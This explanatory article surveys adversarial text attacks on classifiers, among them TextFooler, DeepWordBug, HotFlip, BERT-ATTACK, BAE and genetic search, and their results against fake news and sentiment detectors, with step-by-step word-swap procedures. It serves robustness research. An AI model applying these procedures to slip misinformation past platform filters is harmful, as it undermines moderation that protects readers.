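# Adversarial text perturbation as a robustness test for text classifiers, and what it shows about fake news detection

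## What an adversarial text example is and what it tests

Adversarial text perturbation is a way of testing text classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as spam and not spam, or fake news and real news. The tester alters a text in a way that should not change its category, then checks whether the classifier's answer changes. If it does, the altered text is an adversarial example. Researchers call the classifier under test the victim classifier, a term from computer security that they use even when no one intends harm.

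The idea is older than today's language models. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues noted that spammers could get past filters by adding "good words" to their messages. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that adding faint, specially computed noise to an image could change how neural networks classified it, and language researchers soon looked for the same weakness in text classifiers. Fake news detection is an obvious place to look because large platforms use classifiers to screen posts, and, as Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) point out in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, someone whose post is rejected has every reason to reword it and try again.

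### The definition

Write $f$ for the victim classifier, $x$ for the original text and $x^*$ for the altered one. Write $y(x)$ for the label that $x$ really deserves, whatever $f$ makes of it. An attack on $x$ succeeds when

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad y(x^*) = y(x).$$

A computer can check the left-hand condition by running $f$ twice. The right-hand condition, label preservation, is much harder to check because nobody has a program that returns the correct label for every text. Testers therefore use proxies such as similarity scores, or they ask people.

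The problem hardly comes up with images. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes the standard set-up as a search for the altered input with the smallest distance $\|x - x^*\|$ from the original that still gets a different label from $f$. That formula doesn't mention the correct label, and for images it doesn't need to, because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog when every pixel is a shade off. In text, a small distance doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same. "The senate will now vote" and "The senate will not vote" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings. An example from Przybyła and colleagues replaces "approaching" with "coming" in a headline about radioactive dust, which changes more letters but leaves the headline a false alarm.

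Text also comes in discrete units, so an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount the way they can change an image. An attacker who has an image classifier's internals can compute a gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the input moves the output fastest, and take a small step that way. An attacker can also turn words into lists of numbers and compute a gradient there, but the step usually lands on a point that corresponds to no word. Some attacks then substitute the nearest real word. Most skip the gradient, try edits on the text itself and check how the classifier's output changes.

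*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) states that all changes to language are perceptible. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) notes that a spelling or grammar checker might undo some of them before the text reaches the classifier. So researchers stopped requiring that changes be imperceptible and instead required that they preserve meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) gives the most careful version of this definition, in which an adversarial example must fool the model while meeting constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap with the original text, and whether a human reader would get suspicious. Which constraints apply depends on the context. For example, a typo matters less in a social media post than in an article meant to pass for professional journalism.

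### The four parts of an attack

Attacks on text that look very different can be built from the same components. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents an open-source library that rebuilds 16 published attacks this way. Each attack is a search through possible edits, defined by four choices. The last column below shows these choices for TextFooler, a widely used attack that replaces single words.

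| Part | What it settles | Some options | TextFooler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | When the attack counts as a success | Any change of class; a change to one chosen class | Any change of class |
| Transformation | Which edits the attacker may try | Thesaurus swaps; look-alike characters; words a language model proposes | Swaps with words that lie close by in a numerical map of word meanings |
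| Constraints | Which results to throw out | Limits on word distance; same part of speech; a grammar checker; sentence similarity | Word distance, part of speech, sentence similarity |
| Search | In what order to try edits | Greedy search; beam search; genetic algorithm | Greedy, most influential words first |

Morris and colleagues illustrate an adversarial example with a one-line film review. A classifier built on BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to sort text, rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When TextFooler replaces "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier rates the review as negative with 100% confidence.

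Separating an attack's constraints from its search method helps in interpreting its success rate. Looser constraints give the search more texts to choose from, so a high success rate can come from an effective search or from lax constraints, and you can't tell which from the rate alone.

### Access and goals

NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the tester has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the tester can only submit texts and see the model's answers. Each submission counts as one query.

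Przybyła and colleagues think that neither describes a real content filter well. Platforms don't usually publish their models, and they update them often. But outsiders can still know something about these models, because many teams build on the same few pre-trained language models. Przybyła and colleagues therefore choose grey-box access. The tester sees the victim model's label and numerical score, and knows its general design and training data, but doesn't have its weights.

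Seeing the classifier's score after every edit tells a tester whether that edit helped, which labels alone don't reveal until the label flips. A platform that only takes a post down reveals no score, so grey-box results may exaggerate what an outsider could do in practice. However, someone with the training data can build a surrogate classifier and query it as often as they like.

Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the prediction changes at all, while a targeted attack must produce a particular answer. A classifier with two classes has only one other answer to move to, so the targeting lies in the choice of texts. Przybyła and colleagues count an attack as targeted when the text is non-credible and the victim classifier had correctly flagged it. Success then means that misinformation gets through. An untargeted test also includes changes from credible to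 non-credible, and even edits that correct a wrong answer, which show that the classifier is brittle but would not help a propagandist.

### What the test adds to accuracy

Researchers usually evaluate a classifier by training it on part of the labelled data and counting its correct answers on the rest. This measures how well it does on texts written without the classifier in mind, but not on texts that someone has reworded repeatedly until the classifier gets them wrong.

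A classifier's accuracy can be much lower under attack than on the original text. Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text word by word, on 3,000 positive and negative sentences from film reviews. It classified 77.30% of the evaluation set correctly, but its accuracy fell to 2.23% under attack by TextFooler. This result dates from 2020 and comes from a small model with little training data, so it's a poor guide to how current classifiers perform. It does show that a classifier can do fairly well on held-out text and still fail almost completely under attack.

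The same LSTM kept 23.46% accuracy against DeepWordBug, which edits characters, and 64.57% against HotFlip. HotFlip did the least damage of the three attacks even though it uses gradients and so has the most access to the model, probably because it has a cap on the number of words it may change and TextFooler doesn't. Accuracy under attack therefore depends on both the classifier and the attack. A failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is robust, since a different search might have found an edit that this one missed.

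### "Despite" and "Given"

Przybyła and colleagues give an example from BODEGA, their benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. The attack targeted a BiLSTM, a network that processes text both forwards and backwards, and its task was to flag sentences that use a propaganda technique. One sentence opened with "Despite the hysteria of the left" and claimed that it is impossible to see the Trump administration as anything but firm with Russia. The BiLSTM correctly labelled it propaganda with 94.76% certainty.

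The attacker was BERT-ATTACK, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words that fit the context. It tried 26 reformulations before one worked, which changed "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left" and left the rest of the sentence untouched. The BiLSTM then classified the sentence as "no propaganda" with 54.65% certainty. Since its two class scores add up to 100%, the propaganda score had dropped from 94.76% to 45.35%. It is hard to think of a definition of propaganda that depends so heavily on the word "despite", but a held-out accuracy figure would have counted the original sentence as correct without revealing this dependence.

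Przybyła and colleagues count this as a good adversarial example with a small change in meaning, which seems a little generous. With "despite", the administration's firmness is plain even though the hysteria might obscure it. With "given", the hysteria becomes a reason for the conclusion, which is a different and fairly odd argument. Both versions still call the other side hysterical and claim that only one view is possible, so a person looking for propaganda techniques would probably flag either. An edit can therefore change the meaning without changing the label, and researchers disagree about how much change in meaning to allow.

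### Why detectors that rely on style invite attack

Przybyła and colleagues name three things that an automatic fake news detector can go on: the writing style, the truth of the claims when checked against evidence, and the context in social and traditional media, such as who shares a story and how people respond. (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, count four, because they separate the way a story spreads from the reputation of its source.)

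A classifier with no access to outside facts can do quite well using stylistic cues. *Truth of Varying Shades* (Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, 2017) compared trusted news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Unreliable articles used second-person pronouns 6.73 times as often as trusted ones and swear words 7 times as often, but numbers only 0.43 times as often.

The writer controls all of these stylistic features. A liar can drop the "you", tone down the adverbs and add some figures without changing the lie. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) makes this point about large language models, which can imitate the style of a reputable newspaper quickly and cheaply. Checking claims against evidence is more reliable, at least in principle, because changing what a claim asserts means giving up the original claim. In practice, though, the checker is often a text classifier too,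 and unimportant changes of wording can cause it to make mistakes. Social context depends partly on other people's behaviour, which is harder to fake, though someone with enough fake accounts may still manage it. *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) calls news content by itself an unsatisfactory basis for detection, because people write fake news to mislead.

### Where the labels come from

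Researchers train and test fake news detectors on labelled datasets, and how a dataset's labels were assigned affects what "the correct label stays the same" can mean.

Shu and colleagues built two of the datasets, PolitiFact and GossipCop, as parts of FakeNewsNet. The PolitiFact labels are the verdicts of journalists and subject experts at the fact-checking site of that name. Shu and colleagues then collected the articles those verdicts were about, 432 fake and 624 real. If an article had disappeared, they looked for an archived copy or ran an automated web search for the closest match, so a few labels may be attached to the wrong text.

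The GossipCop dataset covers celebrity news and is named after a website that rated stories from 0 to 10. Shu and colleagues labelled stories that scored below 5 as fake (5,323 articles). Nearly 90% of the site's stories scored that low, which left very few real ones, so they added stories from the entertainment outlet E! Online and labelled everything it published as real (16,817 articles). Nobody checked those articles individually. A detector can therefore do well on GossipCop by learning to recognise E! Online's house style.

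LUN (Labeled Unreliable News) goes further, giving every article the label of its source. Rashkin and colleagues took trusted articles from Gigaword, a large newswire archive, and the rest from seven sites, including The Onion, that they sorted into satire, hoax and propaganda based on US News & World Report's classification. Their results show how much a classifier can rely on the source. When sorting articles into the four types, it reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.91 on sources it had seen in training and 0.65 on new ones. Label preservation is an odd requirement here, because no edit can change a label that means "came from an unreliable site", and if the label means "false", nobody established that the article was false to begin with.

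Wu and colleagues cut all three datasets down to equal numbers of real and fake articles, leaving 450 articles in PolitiFact, 7,916 in GossipCop and 7,500 in LUN. In LUN, they merged satire, hoax and propaganda into one unreliable class. For PolitiFact and GossipCop, they tested on the most recent fifth of the articles. The PolitiFact test set therefore has 90 articles, so each one accounts for more than a percentage point of accuracy. For LUN, they describe a random split but also say that no publisher appears in both training and test data. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless they sampled separately from the two halves of the original dataset.

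FEVER is a dataset of single claims rather than articles. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write claims from Wikipedia sentences and then alter them in ways such as paraphrasing, negating or swapping one entity for another, which produced 185,445 claims. In a separate round, annotators who hadn't seen the source sentence marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and recorded the evidence sentences for the first two verdicts. Their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples themselves and found 4 with the wrong label. A tester who alters a FEVER claim can use the recorded evidence to check whether the original verdict still holds.

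## Attacks that swap characters and words

A typo that most people read past easily can mislead many text classifiers. DeepWordBug, an attack introduced by Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, exploits this difference. A neural network that processes text word by word has a dictionary, often of no more than 50,000 words, and represents each word as a list of numbers (a word vector). All words outside the dictionary share a single vector labelled "unknown". There are about 8 billion strings of seven letters, so a random typo almost never produces another dictionary word. A person reads "Artsit" as "artist", but the network uses the "unknown" vector, which doesn't identify the original word.

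DeepWordBug first ranks the words in a text by how much they matter to the classifier. In the simplest of its four scoring methods, it replaces each word in turn with the "unknown" marker and records how far the classifier's score falls. It then misspells the top-ranked words by swapping, replacing, deleting or adding a letter. The type of edit made little difference, as you would expect if all four lead to the same "unknown" vector. The choice of words seemed to matter much more. With up to 30 character edits per text, an LSTM lost an average of 68% of its original accuracy across eight datasets under the best scoring method, but only 7% when the attack picked words at random.

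Random misspelling lowered the LSTM's accuracy on AG's News, a dataset of short news texts sorted by topic, only from 90.5% to 89.3%. That drop seems a bit small, since the items average about 41 words and 30 misspellings would garble most of an item. The random baseline may have changed fewer words than the real attack did.

A network that builds each word's vector from its letters has no "unknown" vector. When Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked one in *HotFlip*, they found that one wrong character could still move a word's vector next to that of an unrelated word. Changing "local" to "loral" moved its vector closest to that of "moral", and putting an exclamation mark in "past" moved its vector closest to that of "pasturing".

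HotFlip chooses its edits with gradients. Let $J$ be the victim's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. For a given position in the text, let $x^{(a)}$ be the input that equals 1 if the letter there is $a$ and 0 otherwise. HotFlip estimates the effect of changing $a$ to $b$ as

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}.$$

One backward pass through the network gives these derivatives for every letter at every position, so HotFlip can rank all possible single-letter changes without trying them. It combines several changes with a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising versions at each step. On AG's News, HotFlip fooled the network on more than 90% of the texts, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. Changing a single letter, from "mood" to "mooP", in a sentence about Soweto's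 anniversary moved the prediction from World (57%) to Sci/Tech (95%).

BERT is a compromise between these two designs. It has vectors for common words and breaks rarer ones into smaller pieces. A typo that barely changes the spelling of a common word can therefore split it into several fragments, which appeared in many other words in BERT's training data.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) adds more edits to this list. It can put a space inside a short word, use a look-alike character such as "0" for "o", or replace the whole word with one that has a similar vector. It tries five kinds of edit on each important word and keeps the one that lowers the victim classifier's score most. *ReinforceBug* (2021) reran TextBugger on several tasks and found that it changed more than 59% of the words on average, and almost 98% of the web addresses in a set of tweets. A link with a typo no longer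 works, so the attack can count as a success even when it destroys the point of the message.

### TextFooler step by step

A spelling checker cannot detect the replacement of a word with another correctly spelt word, but such a replacement is more likely than a misspelling to change the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried a word-level version of HotFlip with strict limits to preserve meaning and grammar. It produced adversarial examples for only 41 (2%) of the film-review sentences that the target classifier had labelled correctly.

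Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, had far more success with TextFooler, which needs only the victim's scores. It starts by ranking the words. Write $F_Y(X)$ for the victim's score for label $Y$ on text $X$, and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ for the text without word $w_i$. If the victim still predicts $Y$ after the deletion, the importance of the word is the drop in score:

$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}).$$

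If the deletion changes the prediction to another label $\bar{Y}$, TextFooler also adds the amount that the new label gained:

$$I_{w_i} = \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})\big) + \big(F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w_i}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\big).$$

This extra term can change how deletions rank only when there are three or more classes, so it isn't useful for a fake news classifier with two. The two scores add up to 1, so a drop in one label's score raises the other's by the same amount, and the term just doubles the drop. A deletion that changes the label must have taken the original label's score below 0.5, so it already outranks every deletion that didn't.

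TextFooler then drops function words such as "the" from the list and works through the rest, starting with the most important. For each word it does the following:

1. It collects up to 50 candidates whose word vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word's vector. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, and 1 means that they point the same way.
2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech.
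3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those that change the sentence too much according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector.
4. It submits the remaining versions to the victim. If any of them changes the label, it returns the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the swap that lowers the score for the original label most, and moves on to the next word.

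*Is BERT Really Robust?* is unclear about what the attack compares each new version of the text with in step 3. In the prose it is the original text, but in the pseudocode it is the previous version. The difference could matter in a long article, because a hundred small changes can each pass a comparison with the previous version while the text drifts far from the original.

### One sentence worked through

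Suppose a classifier labels the sentence "Officials quietly buried the shocking report" as fake with a score of 0.90. All the scores in this example are invented. TextFooler deletes each word in turn:

| Deleted word | Fake score without it | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| quietly | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| buried | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| the | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| shocking | 0.46 | 0.88 |
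| report | 0.87 | 0.03 |

Without "shocking", the label changes to real, so that word gets the doubled score: 0.44 + 0.44 = 0.88. (TextFooler can't just delete the word and stop there, because it only makes replacements.)

Suppose the word vectors yield "startling", "appalling", "scandal" and "electrifying". Step 2 removes "scandal" because it is a noun, and step 3 removes "electrifying" because it changes the sentence too much. The victim then gives the sentence a fake score of 0.71 with "appalling" and 0.62 with "startling". Neither word changes the label, so TextFooler keeps the lower-scoring "startling" and goes on to "buried".

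Three candidates for "buried" pass the filters. "Interred" gives a fake score of 0.57, "concealed" gives 0.44 and "entombed" gives 0.41. The last two change the label. TextFooler chooses "concealed" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original, even though "entombed" lowers the score further. The classifier labels the new sentence, "Officials quietly concealed the startling report", as real. The attack takes 12 queries: one for the original sentence, six for the deletions and five for the candidates.

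### TextFooler's results

Jin and colleagues attacked three kinds of classifier on 1,000 test texts per dataset. These are their results from 2019 for BERT, in a version with 110 million parameters:

| Dataset | Task | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MR | Sentiment of film-review sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
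| AG's News | Topic | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp | Sentiment of business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake | Fake or real news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The older networks did worse. A convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words, fell from 89.2% to 0.0% accuracy on IMDB after TextFooler changed 3.5% of the words. Guessing would give 50% on this two-class task.

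Jin and colleagues also tested the attack with parts removed. When they picked the words at random and changed the same share of them, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% on MR instead of 11.5%, and 80.8% on AG's News instead of 12.5%. So most of the drop in accuracy comes from how the attack chooses which words to change. Removing the sentence-similarity filter lowered accuracy on MR further, to 6.2%, but made the swaps worse. In a sentence about animated faces, the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the filter and with "diction" when it didn't.

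Even with all the filters on, TextFooler makes some strange choices. It turned "shows the ransom money" into "testify the ransom money". The method has a single vector for each spelling, so a synonym for one sense of "show" can turn up where the writer meant another. (How people judged the altered texts is a matter for a later section.)

*Is BERT Really Robust?* lists a higher success rate for TextFooler (99.7%) than for two earlier attacks, TextBugger (86.7%) and a genetic attack (97.0%), against an LSTM on IMDB. The comparison is loose because the genetic attack's numbers are identical to those in the paper that introduced it, where the target was a different LSTM tested on shortened reviews.

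The swaps also don't transfer well to other classifiers. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT IMDB reviews that had fooled the convolutional network, it still classified 90.2% of them correctly. Gao and colleagues had found that misspellings transferred much better, reducing the accuracy of other LSTMs from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. This must be partly because their networks were more alike. But misspellings also exploit a weakness that all dictionary-based networks share, while a swap like "shocking" to "startling" depends on what one network happened to learn about those two words.

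### PWWS and the genetic attack

TextFooler ranks words by how much the victim classifier relies on them, before checking whether they have useful synonyms. PWWS (Probability Weighted Word Saliency), introduced by Ren, Deng and colleagues in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (2019), uses both factors in its ranking. It takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built thesaurus, and finds the best swap for every word before ranking the words. According to *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021), PWWS then multiplies each word's saliency by the effect of its best swap. Saliency is the change in the victim's confidence when the word is removed, much like TextFooler's importance score.

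In the invented example, suppose WordNet didn't offer "startling", and the best available swap for "shocking" lowered the fake score by only 0.05. If a swap for "buried" lowered it by 0.20, PWWS would probably start with "buried", although "shocking" matters more to the classifier. This ordering avoids wasting changes on important words that have no effective substitute, but it requires PWWS to test synonyms for words it may never change.

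The original PWWS also swaps named entities, such as people and places. The TextAttack version leaves this out because swapping entities requires the whole dataset and the correct labels in advance. This makes the attack more suitable for testing fake news detectors. If a story says that one senator took a bribe, substituting another senator's name changes the accusation and may change whether it is true.

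Both TextFooler and PWWS are greedy, meaning that they make the best available swap at each step and don't go back. They can therefore miss pairs of swaps that do little separately but a lot together. The genetic attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, by Moustafa Alzantot, Yash Sharma and colleagues, instead keeps a population of 60 altered versions of the text. To create each version, it picks a word at random, finds its eight nearest neighbours among the word vectors, and uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding words. It then picks the one that most raises the victim's score for the wrong label.

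If none of the 60 versions fools the victim, the attack creates a new generation. It picks pairs of parents, favouring those with higher scores for the wrong label, and builds a child by taking the word at each position from either parent at random. It then makes one more random swap in the child. The best version so far is carried over unchanged. The attack stops if it hasn't succeeded after 20 generations.

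Against an LSTM trained on IMDB, the genetic search succeeded on 97% of the texts and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy search using the same swaps succeeded on 52% and changed 19%, so using a population clearly helped. But this greedy baseline chose its words at random, and Jin and colleagues' tests show how much that weakens a greedy search. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a genetic search would beat a greedy search that ranked its words properly.

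The genetic attack also has fewer candidate words to choose from than PWWS does. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), its language-model filter removes about 65% of candidates on average, and PWWS has no such filter. A higher success rate for PWWS may therefore only reflect its looser constraints.

Researchers still use genetic search. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) evolves a population of texts to make the classifier assign a wrong label while changing the original as little as possible.

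### Asking BERT for the replacement words

A thesaurus or a list of word vectors gives the same replacements for "poor" whether the sentence is about service or income. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, point out that this could change "The restaurant service was poor" to "The restaurant service was broke". Their attack and BERT-ATTACK both get replacements from BERT, which takes the rest of the sentence into account.

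BERT is a masked language model, trained to predict hidden words in a huge amount of ordinary text. This makes it good at suggesting words that fit a sentence, but those words can change the sentence's meaning. People write "the food was good" and "the food was bad" in similar contexts, so "bad" is a sensible prediction when the hidden word is "good". BERT's training rewards predicting the word that appeared, with no separate penalty for predicting its opposite.

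Word vectors can have the same problem, since many methods build them from the contexts in which words appear. The *TextBugger* paper notes that the nearest neighbour of "worst" can be "better". TextFooler and the genetic attack use vectors adjusted by an extra step called counter-fitting, which masked language models have not had. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes this step as using known synonyms and antonyms to adjust the vectors so that antonyms no longer count as similar words.

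*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) addresses part of the problem by leaving the original word visible while BERT suggests replacements. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", nothing in the rest of the sentence favours "cat" over "dog", so leaving it visible keeps the suggestions closer to the original. BERT-ATTACK first ranks the words much as TextFooler does, except that it masks each word instead of deleting it, and then generates suggestions for all the words in one pass. When BERT has split a word into pieces, the attack combines the suggestions for each piece and keeps the combinations that BERT scores as most likely.

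BERT-ATTACK leaves the original word visible when generating replacements, but this doesn't rule out antonyms. Li and colleagues therefore remove antonyms with a dictionary, but only for sentiment tasks. In a fake news test, the only protection against replacing "rejected" with "approved" is a threshold on sentence similarity. The dictionary filter would also be useful there, because reversing a verb in a news story can make a false claim true.

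BAE hides the word completely, then discards suggestions that make the sentence too dissimilar to the original. Replacements must also be the same part of speech as the original word. Another new feature is that BAE can insert words as well as replace them. When Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked BERT on IMDB, replacement alone reduced its accuracy from 85.0% to 46.0%, insertion alone to 31.0%, and replacing a word and then inserting one beside it to 16.0%. Insertions keep every original word, but in one example they led BERT to label "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises" as negative.

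Garg and Ramakrishnan also ran TextFooler, which reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 32.0%, compared with the 13.6% that Jin and colleagues had reported. The two BERT models started from different accuracies (85.0% and 90.9%, respectively), and Garg and Ramakrishnan set a similarity threshold of 0.8, which may have blocked swaps that the earlier test allowed. Readers can't judge how strong an attack was in a particular test from its name alone.

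Li and colleagues compared three attacks on fine-tuned BERT classifiers. Each cell gives the accuracy left after the attack, followed by the average number of queries per text:

| Dataset | BERT-ATTACK | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG's News | 10.6%; 213 | 12.5%; 357 | 51%; 3,495 |
| Yelp | 5.1%; 273 | 6.6%; 743 | 31.0%; 6,137 |
| IMDB | 11.4%; 454 | 13.6%; 1,134 | 45.7%; 6,493 |
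| Fake | 15.5%; 1,558 | 19.3%; 4,403 | 58.3%; 28,508 |

BERT-ATTACK lowers classifier accuracy only slightly more than TextFooler does, but it needs far fewer changes. On the fake news articles it changed 1.1% of the words, or about ten per article, while TextFooler changed 11.7%, or about a hundred. Some of this advantage may come from looser limits on replacement words, given the missing antonym filter. The genetic attack's results on IMDB and the fake news set come from only 50 texts each.

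Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, studied how classifiers built on BERT and on RoBERTa, a closely related model, internally process texts altered by TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. The altered texts looked like ordinary ones in the early layers and began to stand out only around the tenth of twelve layers. The classifiers were also less confident about the altered texts, which makes sense because the attacks stop as soon as the label changes, often leaving the score just past the decision threshold.

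### Why the fake news classifier held out better

The fake news classifier was more accurate than the topic and sentiment classifiers after each of the three attacks that Li and colleagues compared. The difference isn't large for TextFooler (19.3% against 13.6% for the next most accurate classifier), but Jin and colleagues also found it with both of the older networks they tested.

These articles are about four times as long as the IMDB reviews, which could explain the result. But other findings suggest that longer texts should be easier to attack, because they give the attacker more words to choose from. The genetic attack succeeded on only 70% of texts in a task where the sentences it could change were about nine words long, and Alzantot and colleagues attributed this to the short sentences. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) also suggests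 that longer texts are easier to attack, because its attack did better on IMDB than on AG's News. It adds that the number of classes could explain this instead, since AG's News has four and IMDB has two.

Length could still help the defender if the signs of fake news are spread across the whole article, because many would remain after an attack removed a few. But BERT-ATTACK changed only ten words per article, which suggests that this isn't the full explanation, at least for the articles whose labels it flipped. Length more plausibly limits the genetic attack, which adds roughly one new swap per generation and so can change only about 20 words of an 885-word article in 20 generations.

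The standard BERT model can process at most 512 word pieces at a time, so unless the testers split the articles up, the end of a typical one was cut off. Swaps beyond that point would have no effect, and the share of words changed would be calculated over the whole article, including text the model never processed.

Jin and colleagues found it easy to get a real article classified as fake, but much harder to do the reverse. They call this intuitive and don't give separate figures. As a rough guide, if half the articles were fake and every real one was misclassified, the remaining 19.3% accuracy would mean that nearly two in five fake articles were still classified correctly. One plausible reason is that word swaps make prose clumsier. A phrase like "testify the ransom money" makes an article look less like professional journalism, which pushes the classifier towards "fake" even when the goal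 is to make a fake article look real.

The dataset may also be partly responsible. It comes from a competition on Kaggle, a site for data science contests, and all three of Jin and colleagues' classifiers scored 99.9% on its standard test set. Telling true stories from false ones is harder than that, so the articles probably contain clues unrelated to their truth, such as a publisher's name or formatting. TextFooler can't swap out a name, because names have no synonyms. If the classifier relies on such clues, its resistance to the attack is weak evidence that it can detect fake news.

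The overall figure of 19.3% combines both directions, fake to real and real to fake. A targeted test would count only fake to real, the harder direction, so the figure probably overstates how easily the classifier could be evaded.

### How queries grow with length

TextFooler's cost has two parts. For a text of $n$ words, it makes one query for the original and $n$ for the deletions. It then makes one query for each candidate that passes the filters, so if it tries $k$ words with $c$ candidates each on average, the total is about

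$$1 + n + kc.$$

The attack considers at most 50 candidates per word, regardless of the text's length. If it has to try a fixed share of the words, $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, and so does the total number of queries. Jin and colleagues' measurements fit this fairly well. Against BERT, TextFooler used about 8 queries per word on the 20-word review sentences and about 5 per word on the fake news articles. It used an average of 4,403 queries per fake news article, about 885 to rank the words and the rest to test swaps.

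To reduce queries on long documents, TextBugger submits each sentence separately and starts with those that the victim classifies most confidently. BERT-ATTACK still has to rank every word, but it uses fewer queries on swaps because it needs fewer swaps. PWWS uses more queries at the start because it tests the synonyms of every word before choosing which words to replace first.

The genetic attack, by contrast, takes about the same number of queries for a full run however long the text is. With the settings that Alzantot and colleagues published, each generation takes about 300 queries (four candidates for each of 60 versions, plus one query to score each version), so 20 generations take about 6,000. That is close to the 6,493 that Li and colleagues measured on IMDB but far below their 28,508 for the fake news articles, where they presumably allowed a longer search. Even a small genetic search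 takes much longer than a greedy one. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) used a population of 10 for at most 10 generations, in an attack on explanations of a model's output, and reported an increase of about 250% in time per text.

A researcher with a copy of the classifier can easily run thousands of queries, but a platform would have a good chance of noticing someone who submitted 4,403 versions of the same article.

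The models attacked in these experiments are also small by current standards, and none is a large language model prompted to label an article. If such a model answers only "real" or "fake", deleting one word will usually leave the answer unchanged, so almost every word gets an importance of zero and TextFooler's ranking becomes useless. If the model reports probabilities, TextFooler can run as before, though it needs thousands of calls per article. Its success against BERT in 2019 is weak evidence about how often it would work on these larger models.

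## Attacks that paraphrase whole sentences

TextFooler and similar attacks put each new word where the old one stood, so the sentence keeps its structure. A paraphrase attack rewords a whole phrase or sentence. For example, it could turn "Officials quietly buried the shocking report" into "The report was shocking, so officials made sure that nobody heard about it". The new version mentions the report first, splits the single clause, replaces "quietly buried" with a longer phrase, and sounds more conversational. One-for-one word swaps can't make most of these changes. A paraphrase attack also doesn't need to rank words by importance, so it can work against a classifier that returns only a label.

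### Choosing the syntax in advance

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) describes SCPN, a network trained to paraphrase a sentence into a syntactic form the user chooses. Its input is the sentence and a template, the top two levels of a parse tree (a diagram that breaks a sentence into nested phrases). For "She drove home", the template is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. One network expands the template into a full parse tree, and a second generates a sentence that fits the tree.

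SCPN's training data came from back-translation. Iyyer and colleagues took English sentences with Czech translations and used a machine translation of the Czech back into English as a paraphrase of each original. They parsed more than 50 million of these pairs so that SCPN could learn to reword a sentence to fit a given structure.

For the attack, they drew ten templates at random from the twenty most common and generated a paraphrase for each. They discarded outputs that overlapped too little with the original or scored below 0.7 on sentence similarity. A sentence counted as broken if the victim had labelled it correctly but got at least one paraphrase wrong. The victim was an LSTM, and the baseline was ordinary back-translation with no control over syntax. Crowdworkers then labelled 100 of the adversarial examples for each method and task, to check whether the original label still held:

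| Task | Method | Sentences broken | Examples that kept their label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% |
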